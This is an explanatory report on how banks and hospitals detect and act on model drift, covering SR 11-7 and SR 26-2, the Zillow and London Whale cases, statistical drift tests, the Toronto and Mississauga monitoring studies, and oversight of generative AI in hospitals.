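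The experiment and the Zillow case do not really conflict, because the lenders gained discretion whereas Zillow's analysts lost it. The analysts could change other values in the pricing spreadsheet, but not the amount that the system added afterwards. If they knew something about a home that the algorithm had missed, this overlay could outweigh their correction.

Zillow's staff also had different incentives. The company assessed the analyst on how accurately he valued homes, while its managers had a target for the number of homes to buy and a daily dashboard showing how far behind they were. According to the complaint, the managers kept raising prices despite objections from staff judged on accuracy. The mortgage lenders who sold their loans before 2008 had a similar reason to value volume over accuracy.

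Incentives would also explain why good information did not lead to good adjustments. Everyone at Zillow could see that prices were rising faster than the model predicted. In the spring, a manager who needed more homes had good reason to raise offers, since this would both correct the model and help her meet her target. Once price growth slowed, correcting the model meant lowering offers and buying fewer homes, which made the target harder to meet. Bank supervisors try to guard against this conflict by requiring "effective challenge", critical review by people who are independent of the business and have enough standing to get a model changed.

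## How are banks told to question and monitor their models?

Effective challenge became part of American bank supervision in April 2011, when the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued guidance known as SR 11-7. On 17 April 2026 they replaced it with a shorter text, SR 26-2, which they issued with a third supervisor, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC). The new text keeps effective challenge, but only as a recommendation. Under the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), supervisors will not criticise a bank just for departing from the guidance.

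Both texts are about model risk, the danger that a bank loses money or makes bad decisions because a model is wrong or misused. Distribution shift is one cause. The FDIC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2024), the agency's version of SR 11-7, explains that a bank can use a model outside the conditions it was built for. The bank may do this on purpose, by applying the model to a new product, or without realising it, as customers and markets change.

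### Three conditions for effective challenge

SR 26-2 sets three conditions for the people who carry out effective challenge, which are expertise, independence and standing.

The expertise needed to question a model includes knowledge of the business as well as statistics. A statistician who knew nothing about lending could confirm every calculation in a credit model and still miss that the bank had started lending to a different kind of customer.

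Independence means that reviewers can be objective about the model. SR 11-7 was more specific, saying that reviewers should generally have no stake in whether a model passes and that banks could tie reviewers' pay to the quality of their reviews. SR 26-2 adds that a review's quality depends on its rigour, not on how the bank organises its risk management staff.

Standing is the ability to get something done about a bad model. In 2011 the supervisors suggested testing for it by checking whether a review had led the bank to change its models or how it used them.

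At least one of these conditions was missing in the earlier failures at Zillow and the mortgage lenders of 2006. Zillow's pricing analysts had expertise and no obvious reason to want high offers, but they had no standing. The lenders' loan officers knew they had stopped checking borrowers' jobs, but they were not independent, because their employers were making money from skipping the checks.

The supervisors had noticed this second problem by 2011. SR 11-7 warns that people who use a model rarely object to results that favour them, and may think a model is safe because business is going well. It therefore advises banks to seek criticism from outside the department that uses the model. SR 26-2 encourages "constructive engagement" with users but leaves out this warning.

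### What a bank should do once a model is in use

Reviewers check a model before the bank starts using it, but a shift can only appear afterwards. SR 26-2 describes two kinds of later check. In outcomes analysis, the bank compares the model's predictions with what happened. In ongoing monitoring, it checks whether the model still works as expected, given any changes in products, customers, data or markets.

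The difference matters in lending because outcomes take a long time to appear. As an example, SR 11-7 describes a bank that changes its lending standards without updating its credit model, and makes costly decisions before anyone can see that the model has worsened. For models that predict far ahead, it recommends adding tests over shorter periods.

SR 26-2 lists overlays, adjustment and redevelopment as possible responses when a model no longer performs as expected, and leaves the choice to the bank's own policy. An overlay is the quickest, as bankers found in 2020. SR 11-7 also accepted cautious adjustments, but warned that they were no excuse for failing to improve the model and might not stay cautious over time.

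### A credit model under review

In a hypothetical example of how these steps fit together, a bank uses a model to predict whether personal loan applicants will default within a year, and refuses anyone with a predicted risk above 10%. In January it starts accepting applications through a price-comparison website. Three months later, its applicants have noticeably lower scores.

Many lenders measure such a change with the population stability index. They divide applicants into score bands and compare each band's share of current applicants, a, with its share in the training data, e. The index adds up one term for each band:

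index = sum of (a − e) × ln(a / e)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. Each term is zero if the band's share has not changed and positive if it has risen or fallen.

| Score band | Predicted default rate | Share in training data | Share now | Contribution to index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 12% | 10% | 24% | 0.123 |
| Second | 6% | 20% | 30% | 0.041 |
| Third | 3% | 40% | 32% | 0.018 |
| Fourth | 1.5% | 20% | 9% | 0.088 |
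| Highest | 0.5% | 10% | 5% | 0.035 |

The total is about 0.30. By a common rule of thumb, a value below 0.1 means little change, and a value above 0.25 means a large one. SR 26-2 lets each bank set its own thresholds, and this bank has chosen 0.25, so the result triggers a review.

The index does not show that the model is wrong. The average predicted default rate among applicants has risen from about 4% to 5.8%, but a good model should predict that rise if the website is simply sending riskier people. In that case, the model would have handled a covariate shift well. The index would also miss a pure concept shift. For example, it would be zero if the new applicants had the same scores as the old ones but defaulted twice as often.

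The index can also raise false alarms. Even when nothing has changed, it averages roughly the number of bands minus one, divided by the number of applicants. A small lender with five bands and 40 applicants a month would get an average of about 0.1 from chance alone.

A reviewer from outside the lending department therefore asks whether website customers are riskier than other customers with the same score. She can't wait a year for defaults, so she counts early missed payments in the second band. Based on the model's past results, 40 of every 2,000 of these borrowers (2%) should miss a payment within three months. So far, 43 of the 2,000 customers who came to the bank directly have missed one, compared with 70 of the 2,000 who came through the website. Chance would rarely move either number more than about 12 away from 40, so the model seems to work for the first group and understate the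 risk of the second by a factor of 1.75.

The head of lending objects that the website is bringing in most of the bank's new business and that profits are up. The reviewer replies that profits would be up even if the loans were bad, because they are too new to have defaulted. Whether she wins the argument depends on her standing. In this bank, a committee that does not report to the head of lending decides.

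The committee adds an overlay that multiplies the predicted risk of every website applicant by 1.75. Those in the second band go from 6% to 10.5%, so the bank now refuses them. Those in the third band go from 3% to 5.25% and pay more interest. The committee also orders a new model, to be built when a year of default data is available.

The overlay has two weaknesses. The reviewer measured the error only in the second band, so the higher price for the third band is a guess. And because the bank now refuses second-band applicants from the website, it will not find out whether they improve.

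Whoever signed the contract with the website probably knew about this shift first. A report from that person, like a nurse's report of a new laboratory test, could have started the review before any applications arrived.

### Why overrides disappeared from the guidance

SR 11-7 told banks to record when staff ignored, altered or reversed a model's output, to ask why, and to track how those decisions turned out. Frequent overrides, or overrides that consistently improved results, were often a sign that the model needed revision or redevelopment. This was the guidance's most direct link between staff judgments about individual cases and the detection of general faults in a model.

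The word "override" does not appear in SR 26-2, although the text still says that feedback from users can improve models. The supervisors do not explain the omission. They may only have wanted a shorter text with less detailed instructions, and banks can still count overrides. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that announced the new guidance, also withdrew the OCC's separate 1997 guidance on credit scoring models.

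SR 11-7 treated a high override rate, or overrides that consistently improved a model's performance, as likely signs that the model needed revision. The second sign is better because it depends on results. A high override rate may reflect the staff more than the model, as with the American probation officers whose overrides made predictions worse.

Suppose loan officers approve 200 applicants whom the model would have refused, and whose average predicted risk of default is 12%. If the predictions are accurate, about 24 will default. If only 10 do, the officers probably have information that the model doesn't use. But that alone does not reveal a shift, because the officers may always have been good at picking the safest people from a risky group. To detect a shift, the bank would need to compare years. If such loans used to default as often as the model predicted and now default much less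 often, either the applicants or the officers have changed.

Because of the selective labels problem, this works only for loans the officers approved.

### What else changed in 2026

| Subject | SR 11-7 (2011) | SR 26-2 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Review of each model | At least once a year | As often as the model's purpose and other circumstances warrant |
| Results persistently outside the acceptable range | The bank should redevelop the model | Adjustment, recalibration or redevelopment may be warranted |
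| Use before a full review | Possible if, for example, data are lacking, with other controls | Also possible for an urgent business need, with suitable controls |
| Overrides | Record, explain and track them | Not mentioned |
| Banks it mainly concerns | No general size limit, though the FDIC later exempted most banks with under $1 billion in assets | Those with over $30 billion in assets |

SR 26-2 also defines a model more narrowly. It excludes simple arithmetic, such as many spreadsheet calculations, and software that follows fixed rules not based on statistical, economic or financial theory. An ordinary credit model still counts, even if it uses machine learning.

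The guidance excludes generative AI, which produces text and other content, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks by itself, because the supervisors consider them too new and fast-changing. The OCC's bulletin promised a public request for information about banks' use of AI "in the near future". In July, CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) still described the request as planned, and news coverage by early December showed no sign that it had been issued.

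The OCC (2026) published a framework in November to help its examiners assess "Super Intelligence", the US government's new name for AI. The framework mainly covers generative and agentic systems, and SR 26-2 still applies to other models. According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), the framework creates no new expectations for banks.

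The framework separates two jobs for people. A human "in the loop" approves each output before the bank uses it, and a human "on the loop" watches the system and can step in. The human in the loop is well placed to correct a single case, while the one on the loop has a better chance of detecting a shift, but only if the bank provides figures on many cases at once.

Britain and Canada have gone further on some points. Since May 2024, the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises British banks, has applied its principles to banks that use internal models to calculate how much capital they need. It expects each bank to make a named senior manager responsible for model risk. Canada's guideline, due to take effect in May 2027, covers insurers as well as banks and explicitly includes AI.

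### The London Whale

In January 2012, less than ten months after SR 11-7 appeared, JPMorgan Chase approved a new value-at-risk model that helped hide one of the largest trading losses in banking history. The model covered the bank's Chief Investment Office, which invested deposits that the bank had not lent out. The office's London traders held large positions in credit derivatives, which pay out if companies default. Other traders called one of them the London Whale because the positions were so large. The positions lost about $6.2 billion in 2012.

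That January the office was over its risk limit. The new model cut the office's value at risk from $132 million to $66 million, according to the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, which ended the breach without the office reducing its positions. The bank went back to the old model in May.

In its 2013 report on what had gone wrong, JPMorgan's own task force found that staff ran the model by copying figures by hand between spreadsheets. One formula was supposed to divide the change in a rate by the average of the old and new rates, but divided it by their sum. If a rate rose from 4% to 5%, the formula would record a change of 11% instead of 22%. The error made markets look about half as volatile as they were.

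A separate model review group at the bank examined the model. The group knew about the manual spreadsheets and called the process error-prone, but approved the model on the understanding that the office would automate the process, which never happened. The group did little testing against past results. The task force found some evidence that the reviewers had hurried because the office wanted the model quickly.

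This model could fail without any change in the markets, so the case is not an example of distribution shift, but it does test whether a review can stop a bad model when its users want it approved. Officially, the reviewers were independent and could refuse approval, but they accepted a promise to fix a known weakness later.

Supporters of effective challenge can fairly reply that JPMorgan did not follow the guidance. SR 11-7 recommends testing an old model and its replacement against the same outcomes, and warns that spreadsheets built by users are especially prone to error. But if every review that fails is classed as ineffective, no failure could count as evidence against effective challenge, and a bank would learn whether its reviews were effective only after a loss.

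### Evidence from many banks

Direct evidence on model review is scarce because banks and supervisors keep most review results confidential. The closest evidence concerns risk management in general. In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (2013), Andrew Ellul and Vijay Yerramilli scored large American banking groups on the strength and independence of their risk management. The score depended partly on the chief risk officer's standing, measured by position and pay relative to other executives. Groups with higher scores before the 2008 crisis had fewer bad loans and performed better during it.

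This fits the idea that standing matters, but cautious banks may both appoint powerful risk officers and take fewer risks. The study also does not show whether those officers changed any models.

In *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (2022), Markus Behn, Rainer Haselmann and Vikrant Vig studied German banks that could use their own models, once supervisors had approved them, to help determine how much capital they had to hold. A lower estimate of default risk let them hold less capital. The approved models systematically predicted too few defaults, yet the banks charged higher interest on the loans concerned, which suggests that they knew the loans were riskier than the models implied. If so, they had the information to correct the models but a financial reason not to use it.

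### Was it right to loosen the guidance?

Davis Polk, a law firm that advises banks, writes that examiners had long treated SR 11-7 as if it were law, and that it was widely seen as too prescriptive yet unclear in important places. The OCC had already told small banks in 2025 that the old guidance did not require them to validate their models every year.

There is a good argument for the new approach, even for someone worried about distribution shift. Reviewers have limited time, and a yearly check of a model that hardly matters takes time away from one that decides thousands of loans. Refusing to use models also has drawbacks, since people are often worse than models at predicting default. The American Banker opinion article *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* says that SR 11-7 was meant to fight the risk of using bad models, while SR 26-2 also recognises the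 risk of not using models.

Critics have focused on what the new text omits. Another opinion article, American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, complains that bankers must work out for themselves how to manage AI, especially agentic AI. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that in October the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee asked supervisors to scrap recent policies that make it harder for examiners to criticise banks. The request was prompted by new risks from AI but concerned supervision in general.

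Supervisors can still act if poor management of models leads to a violation of law or an "unsafe or unsound" practice. How much this protects against model failures depends on how that phrase is defined. The OCC's *Agencies Issue Final Rule to Prioritize Material Financial Risks* (2026) announced a single definition in August, as part of an effort to focus examiners on material financial risks. A credit model that has begun to drift may not look like a material risk until loans start to default, so a warning may come late.

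The loss of enforceability may matter most to reviewers. Under SR 11-7, a reviewer arguing with the head of lending could point out that examiners would object if the bank ignored her, so some of her authority came from the supervisor. Under SR 26-2, she has to rely more on whatever authority the bank gives her. Banks whose managers already listen to reviewers will probably notice little difference, but reviewers at a bank like JPMorgan in January 2012 would lose that argument for being heard.

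## Can software detect a shift better than people, and who acts on the warning?

The population stability index, which lenders use to compare new applicants with old ones, is a simple kind of automatic monitoring. A program can repeat such a comparison every night on thousands of cases, far more than any clinician sees, which gives software a large advantage in detecting gradual shifts. Software is much less useful for working out what caused a shift, and somebody still has to decide how to respond.

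### How a monitor compares new data with old

A two-sample test checks whether two sets of data differ by more than chance would explain. To detect a shift, it compares data from recent weeks with the model's training data or data from its first months in use.

Suppose four earlier patients had predicted risks of 2%, 3%, 4% and 5%, and four recent patients have 6%, 7%, 8% and 9%. The averages differ by four percentage points. To check whether this could be chance, the program pools the eight patients and splits them into two groups of four in every possible way. Of the 70 splits, only the real one and the same split with the groups swapped produce a gap of four points. If arrival time made no difference, a gap this large would occur about 3% of the time. This figure is the p-value, and many monitors raise an alarm when it is below 5%.

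Comparing averages would miss some changes, such as an influx of both very young and very old patients. Many monitors instead use the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which depends on how similar pairs of patients are:

MMD² = average similarity within the old set + average similarity within the new set − 2 × average similarity between the sets

Similarity is close to 1 for two nearly identical patients and close to 0 for two very different ones. If the average similarity is 0.6 both within each set and between the sets, the result is 0.6 + 0.6 − 1.2 = 0. If the average between the sets is only 0.4, the result is 0.6 + 0.6 − 0.8 = 0.4. The program then reshuffles the patients many times, as in the small example, to calculate how often chance would produce a result this large.

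An X-ray contains too many pixels to compare directly. In *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024) used a neural network to compress each image into 512 numbers and ran the drift test on those. They also ran it on the diagnostic model's 14 outputs, and on both together. None of these tests requires knowing whether the patient was ill.

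Outcome-based monitoring uses recorded outcomes to recalculate the AUROC, the calibration or another measure of accuracy. This gives more direct evidence of whether the model still works than monitoring without outcomes does, but the evidence comes late and treatment can distort it.

### What each kind of monitor misses

*A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* (Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan, 2022) points out that covariate shift is the only kind of shift that anyone can identify without outcomes. Concept shift can leave the inputs unchanged, as could have happened when American mortgage lenders stopped checking borrowers' jobs. A prevalence shift usually changes the inputs, because people with the outcome differ from people without it, but the alarm would look the same as one for a covariate shift.

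Input tests also raise alarms about changes that do no harm. *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?* (Badea, Rotaru and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated this with two chest X-ray models. Each model turns an image into 1,024 numbers and then calculates its outputs as weighted sums of them. Some changes to these numbers cancel out. If an output is 2a + b, for example, raising a by 1 and lowering b by 2 leaves it the same. The researchers made such changes at three strengths in each model. A monitor that tracked a summary of the 1,024 numbers raised an alarm in all six cases, and one that tracked five of the model's outputs raised none.

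The researchers also altered the images in 30 ways, such as blurring or rotating them. The first monitor raised an alarm for 97% of the alterations and the second for 52%. Measures based on the internal numbers predicted the rise in the model's mean squared error no better than a guess based on the average. The change in the average predicted probability was the best guide to that rise, but one of the internal measures best predicted loss of ranking ability. A hospital should therefore decide which kind of error it is most worried about before it chooses a monitor. The percentages would probably be different on a real ward, because both models fell short of the researchers' own standard of accuracy even on unaltered images, and blurring an image does not closely reproduce the change to a new hospital.

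Ginsberg and colleagues tried to build a test that responds only to harmful covariate shift. Their program trains extra models to match the original model on its training data and to disagree with it as often as possible on the new cases. If the new cases resemble the old ones, the extra models can rarely disagree without breaking the pattern they learned in training. If they disagree much more often on new cases than on a fresh sample of old ones, the training data did not determine the right answer for the new cases. The test worked in their experiments with as few as ten new cases, which could make it useful for a small hospital.

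### COVID-19 as a test of the monitors

Kore and colleagues tested their monitors on 239,235 chest X-rays from a three-site hospital system in Mississauga, near Toronto, taken between 2016 and 2020. The diagnostic model's average AUROC over the 14 findings barely changed during the first wave of COVID-19. The test that combined images and outputs detected both the arrival of the disease and the end of the first wave, though with a delay.

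Anyone who watched only the AUROC would have missed the shift, but not necessarily a failure, since the stable AUROC may mean that the model still ranked patients well for those 14 findings. COVID-19 was not one of them, so the AUROC could not measure how the model handled the new disease.

COVID-19 produced a pattern of cloudy patches in both lungs that had been uncommon before March 2020, and fewer patients were coming in with other diseases. Kore and colleagues write that both changes were obvious to radiologists. The software was slower, partly because it compared 30-day blocks of images with a 30-day gap between them and waited longer when there were too few images.

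Software should do better than people with changes that no single radiologist would notice, but it needs a lot of images. The researchers replaced part of a recent sample with images from one group of patients. With 4,000 images in each set, replacing 5% with images of people aged 18 to 35 was enough to trigger an alarm. For people aged 65 and over, it took 30%. One reason may be that young patients were only 6% of the total, so replacing 5% nearly doubled their share, while replacing 30% raised the share of older patients only from 62% to about 73%. Group size can't be the whole explanation, because the test was better at detecting extra inpatients, who were common, than extra outpatients, who were rarer. With 500 images in each set, the test never detected an increase in male patients, even when the researchers replaced half of the sample.

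An alarm also does not show whether the model has become better or worse. *Scalable Drift Monitoring in Medical Imaging AI* (2024) describes a monitor that detected the pandemic's effect on chest X-rays from Massachusetts. From May 2020, the diagnostic model became better at detecting lung opacity (cloudy areas), despite large changes in the data. Its accuracy on collapsed lungs fluctuated widely, as it had before the pandemic.

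### The Toronto study

Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, also used the alarm to update the model. They used the records of 143,049 patients on general medical wards at seven Toronto hospitals between 2010 and August 2020. Their model predicted every 24 hours whether a patient would die in hospital within the next two weeks. The monitor used an MMD test to compare the model's outputs from the latest 14 days with earlier outputs.

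It detected differences between teaching and community hospitals, and between patients from nursing homes and others. It also detected changes in how often one hospital ordered two blood tests, D-dimer (for clots) and BNP (for heart failure). These changes coincided with a fall of 0.12 in the model's AUROC for patients with respiratory diseases. A doctor could easily have noticed that she was ordering fewer D-dimer tests, but would have had little reason to connect this with the model's estimates for patients with lung disease.

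The monitor found no shift when two of the hospitals adopted the more sensitive troponin test in February 2015. Finlayson and colleagues had used that change as an example of what clinicians should report. Perhaps the new test made little difference to a model with 91 inputs. But this kind of monitor can miss concept shift, so the lack of an alert is only weak evidence that the model was unaffected. The laboratory's announcement would have been a more reliable warning.

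The monitor found no COVID-19 shift when the researchers compared the whole pandemic period with earlier years. Using the 14-day window, it found one in April 2020, the month Michigan's hospital paused its sepsis alerts after nurses complained. The comparison slightly favors the software, because the Toronto researchers ran it on stored records, while the nurses were reacting to live alerts.

When the monitor raised an alarm, the researchers retrained the model on recent patients. This worked better than retraining at fixed intervals, and better than leaving the model alone during the pandemic. The best version used the previous 60 days of data, and longer training erased what the model had learned from earlier patients. In Munich, by contrast, a surgical model retrained with first-wave data did worse than the old one.

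Unlike the alarm, the update also needed patient outcomes, so a hospital that detects a change in its patients has to wait to retrain the model until it knows which of the new patients died. Subasri and colleagues also chose their settings by trying many combinations on stored records. A hospital facing a new disease gets only one attempt, so it would probably do less well.

### Simpler warning signs

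A hospital may not need an elaborate test to detect a shift. Kopanitsa followed four models in routine use, and also recorded how often inputs were missing or late and compared these figures with the models' calibration. The table shows the results for the two models that used alerts or escalation lists on hospital wards. A more negative number means that a rise in the signal more closely tracked worsening calibration.

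| Signal | Intensive care transfers | Sepsis |
|---|---|---|
| Missing inputs | −0.42 | −0.38 |
| Late data | −0.35 | −0.27 |
| How common the outcome was | −0.18 | −0.16 |
| Clinicians' responses to alerts | −0.07 | −0.06 |
| Patients' demographics | −0.05 | −0.04 |

Missing and late data often increased before calibration worsened, and the hospital could count them immediately. The gaps were mostly in recent vital signs, pending laboratory results and unfinished notes. Clinicians' responses, including overrides, showed no clear link with the decline in calibration. This suggests that overrides may not be a useful warning, but evidence from two models at one organisation is not enough to be sure.

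The finding fits the case of the Pennsylvania cancer model, which missed more dying patients when blood tests became less frequent. By the sample-size formula used earlier, about 300 appointments would have been enough to detect the rise in missing laboratory results. The study recorded roughly that many appointments each day.

### Working out the cause

Software is weakest at identifying the cause of a shift. According to Kore and colleagues, there is no trustworthy automated way to do it. Some programs rank the inputs that contributed most to a change, but statisticians dispute the most popular ranking method. In Toronto, the researchers already knew when the hospital had reduced its blood tests and ran the monitor over those periods. A hospital that received the same alarm without that knowledge would have had to ask its staff what had changed.

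If a monitor tests a model every day and sounds an alarm whenever the p-value is below 0.05, it will raise about 18 false alarms a year even if nothing changes. With 20 models, that is about one a day, and the people who receive them could develop alert fatigue, as nurses do. Subasri and colleagues got their best results with a threshold of 0.01, which would reduce false alarms to about four a year for each model.

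Some alarms are correct but trivial. A specialist in hospital information systems quoted in *Managing a “responsibility vacuum” in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare* (Owens, Griffen and Damaraju, 2025) said that predictions "always" drift, with the season and even between Monday and Friday.

Kore and colleagues suggest using an input alarm to decide when to run a proper check of accuracy. The alarm can also warn that the sample used for the check no longer matches the patients. Suppose a model is wrong for 8% of men and 20% of women, and a hospital checks it each month on 90 men and 10 women to match its usual mix of patients. The check will show an error rate of about 9%. If the proportions reverse and nobody adjusts the sample, the check will still show about 9%, but the true rate will be about 19%.

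Clinicians can supply the missing explanation if someone asks them, but they struggle to see a pattern in scattered cases. An interviewee in the study by Owens and colleagues imagined a tool that worked badly for middle-aged Muslim women. One nurse might notice a mistake and another a similar one months later, but each would regard it as a one-off. Software could group these cases if the hospital records the relevant characteristics. Kore and colleagues could not test for differences by race or ethnicity because the Mississauga hospitals did not collect that information.

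### Who is responsible for acting

Owens and colleagues interviewed 21 people who worked on medical AI, including clinicians, computer scientists, lawyers and specialists in hospital information systems. Nearly all knew that models deteriorate, and most could describe a failure. Hospitals had discovered nearly all of these failures by chance. In one case, a laboratory computer system had produced wrong results for six months before a researcher noticed that the data made no sense.

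The interviewees disagreed about who should do the monitoring. A machine learning researcher thought it was not a researcher's job. Another computer scientist said hospital IT departments were too busy "keeping the lights on". A legal expert compared relying on the doctor to sending every football player off the field except the goalkeeper. Owens and colleagues call the result a "responsibility vacuum" and argue that it is partly deliberate, because a hospital may avoid liability for harm it never knew about. The interviews are stronger evidence that nobody was responsible for monitoring than that anyone avoided it on purpose, and 21 people recruited partly through personal contacts cannot represent all hospitals.

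*A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* reports that in 2024, 58.1% of US hospitals monitored their models after introducing them, but most of these had no continuous check for drift. The figure appears to cover hospitals that used predictive AI and monitored all or most of their models, and about another fifth monitored some or a few. A hospital could answer yes even if it checked a model only once a year, as a senior manager in the interview study said his own hospital did at first.

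In the national survey behind that figure, three-quarters of the hospitals said more than one group was accountable for evaluating their models. This could mean that several groups are looking for problems, or that each assumes another is. This finding does not show whether any of them can switch a model off, as Michigan's committee could.

In November 2026 Marcus Schabacker, who heads ECRI, an American nonprofit that works on the safety of medical technology, urged hospitals to settle that question before they buy an AI device. According to Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026), he asked, "Who has the authority?" A hospital needs someone who can override the device immediately, someone who can suspend it across a whole unit, and someone who can decide that it is safe to use again. The last decision matters because the Munich model recovered within months without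 any change.

A hospital could also make one person responsible. Federal rules already require each American hospital laboratory to have a director and to check a new test locally, even if the FDA has approved it. One of the people Owens and colleagues interviewed was working on a similar arrangement for AI.

### What the law requires

American law puts most of the duty on manufacturers. They must report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, and hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries that a device may have caused. These rules work better for a broken pump than for a risk score that has become four points too high, because it is hard to link one patient's death to such an error. Since 2022, manufacturers have also been able to get FDA approval in advance for planned changes to a device, which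 makes it easier to update a model after a shift.

Many hospital models fall outside these rules because the FDA has limited authority over much of the AI that hospitals use. The agency is still working out how to measure the performance of the devices it does regulate once they are in use. Schabacker said the FDA had given ECRI a contract to help develop a method, but he gave no timetable. ECRI has also begun accepting reports of AI problems through its existing network for reporting faulty devices.

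The European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires organisations that use high-risk AI to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. High-risk AI includes many medical devices and the credit scoring of individuals. The people overseeing a system must be able to spot unexpected performance, remain aware of automation bias and stop the system. An organisation that has reason to think a system poses a risk must suspend it and inform the supplier and the authorities. Suppliers must also monitor their systems for as long as they are in use.

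The Act therefore covers both noticing a shift and acting on it, and the authority it requires resembles the "standing" that American bank supervisors want reviewers to have. But requiring a hospital to name a competent person does not enable that person to detect a shift, which would still take figures on many patients. The duties are not yet in force for medical devices. They were originally due to start in August 2027, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them further.

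### General-purpose language models

More American hospitals now use generative AI than predictive AI. Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026), in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, found that 77% of hospitals used generative AI in 2025, up from 32% a year earlier. They most often used it to write clinical notes from recorded conversations between doctors and patients. Among hospitals with generative AI, 85% got at least some of it from outside developers other than their records supplier.

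A general-purpose language model is harder to monitor than a sepsis score. A two-sample test needs a reference set, and vendors generally do not disclose their training data, so a hospital can't check whether its patients resemble the cases the model learned from. It can instead use its own records from the months when it first tested the model as the reference set. An alarm would then mean that the patients had changed since those months, but the absence of an alarm would not show that the model had ever suited them.

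The vendor may also replace the model while the patients stay the same. Strictly speaking, this is not distribution shift, and a monitor that tracks only inputs would not detect it. A hospital can catch such a change by rerunning a fixed set of cases after every update. If the old version left a drug allergy out of 4 summaries in 200 and the new one leaves it out of 14, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. But the fixed set will gradually stop resembling current patients, so the hospital has to monitor its inputs as well.

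Checking clinical summaries is expensive because there is no single outcome to compare each one with, so someone has to read it. A second language model could check them far more cheaply, and similar software already checks some diagnostic models. Kore and colleagues, for example, used a program that labeled X-rays by reading radiologists' reports. They warn that a shift can distort these automatic labels too. Doctors tend to write more negatively about obese patients, so if a hospital began to treat more of them, the labels could become less accurate and hide a change in the diagnostic model's performance. Two language models trained on similar text could also make the same mistake. A hospital that used one model to check another would need clinicians to grade a random sample of the same summaries, and to do so again after each update to either model.

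Generative AI can also shift the data that a hospital's existing models rely on. Some risk models use clinical notes, and if software starts writing those notes, it may record more symptoms than a hurried doctor did, or describe them differently. The doctors would know that their notes had changed, but they might not know which risk models used them.

Acting on a warning is harder when a vendor controls the model. A hospital can recalibrate its own sepsis score or return to the previous version. If a vendor's language model gets worse after an update, the hospital can complain or stop using it, but it can return to the old version only if the vendor still offers it.
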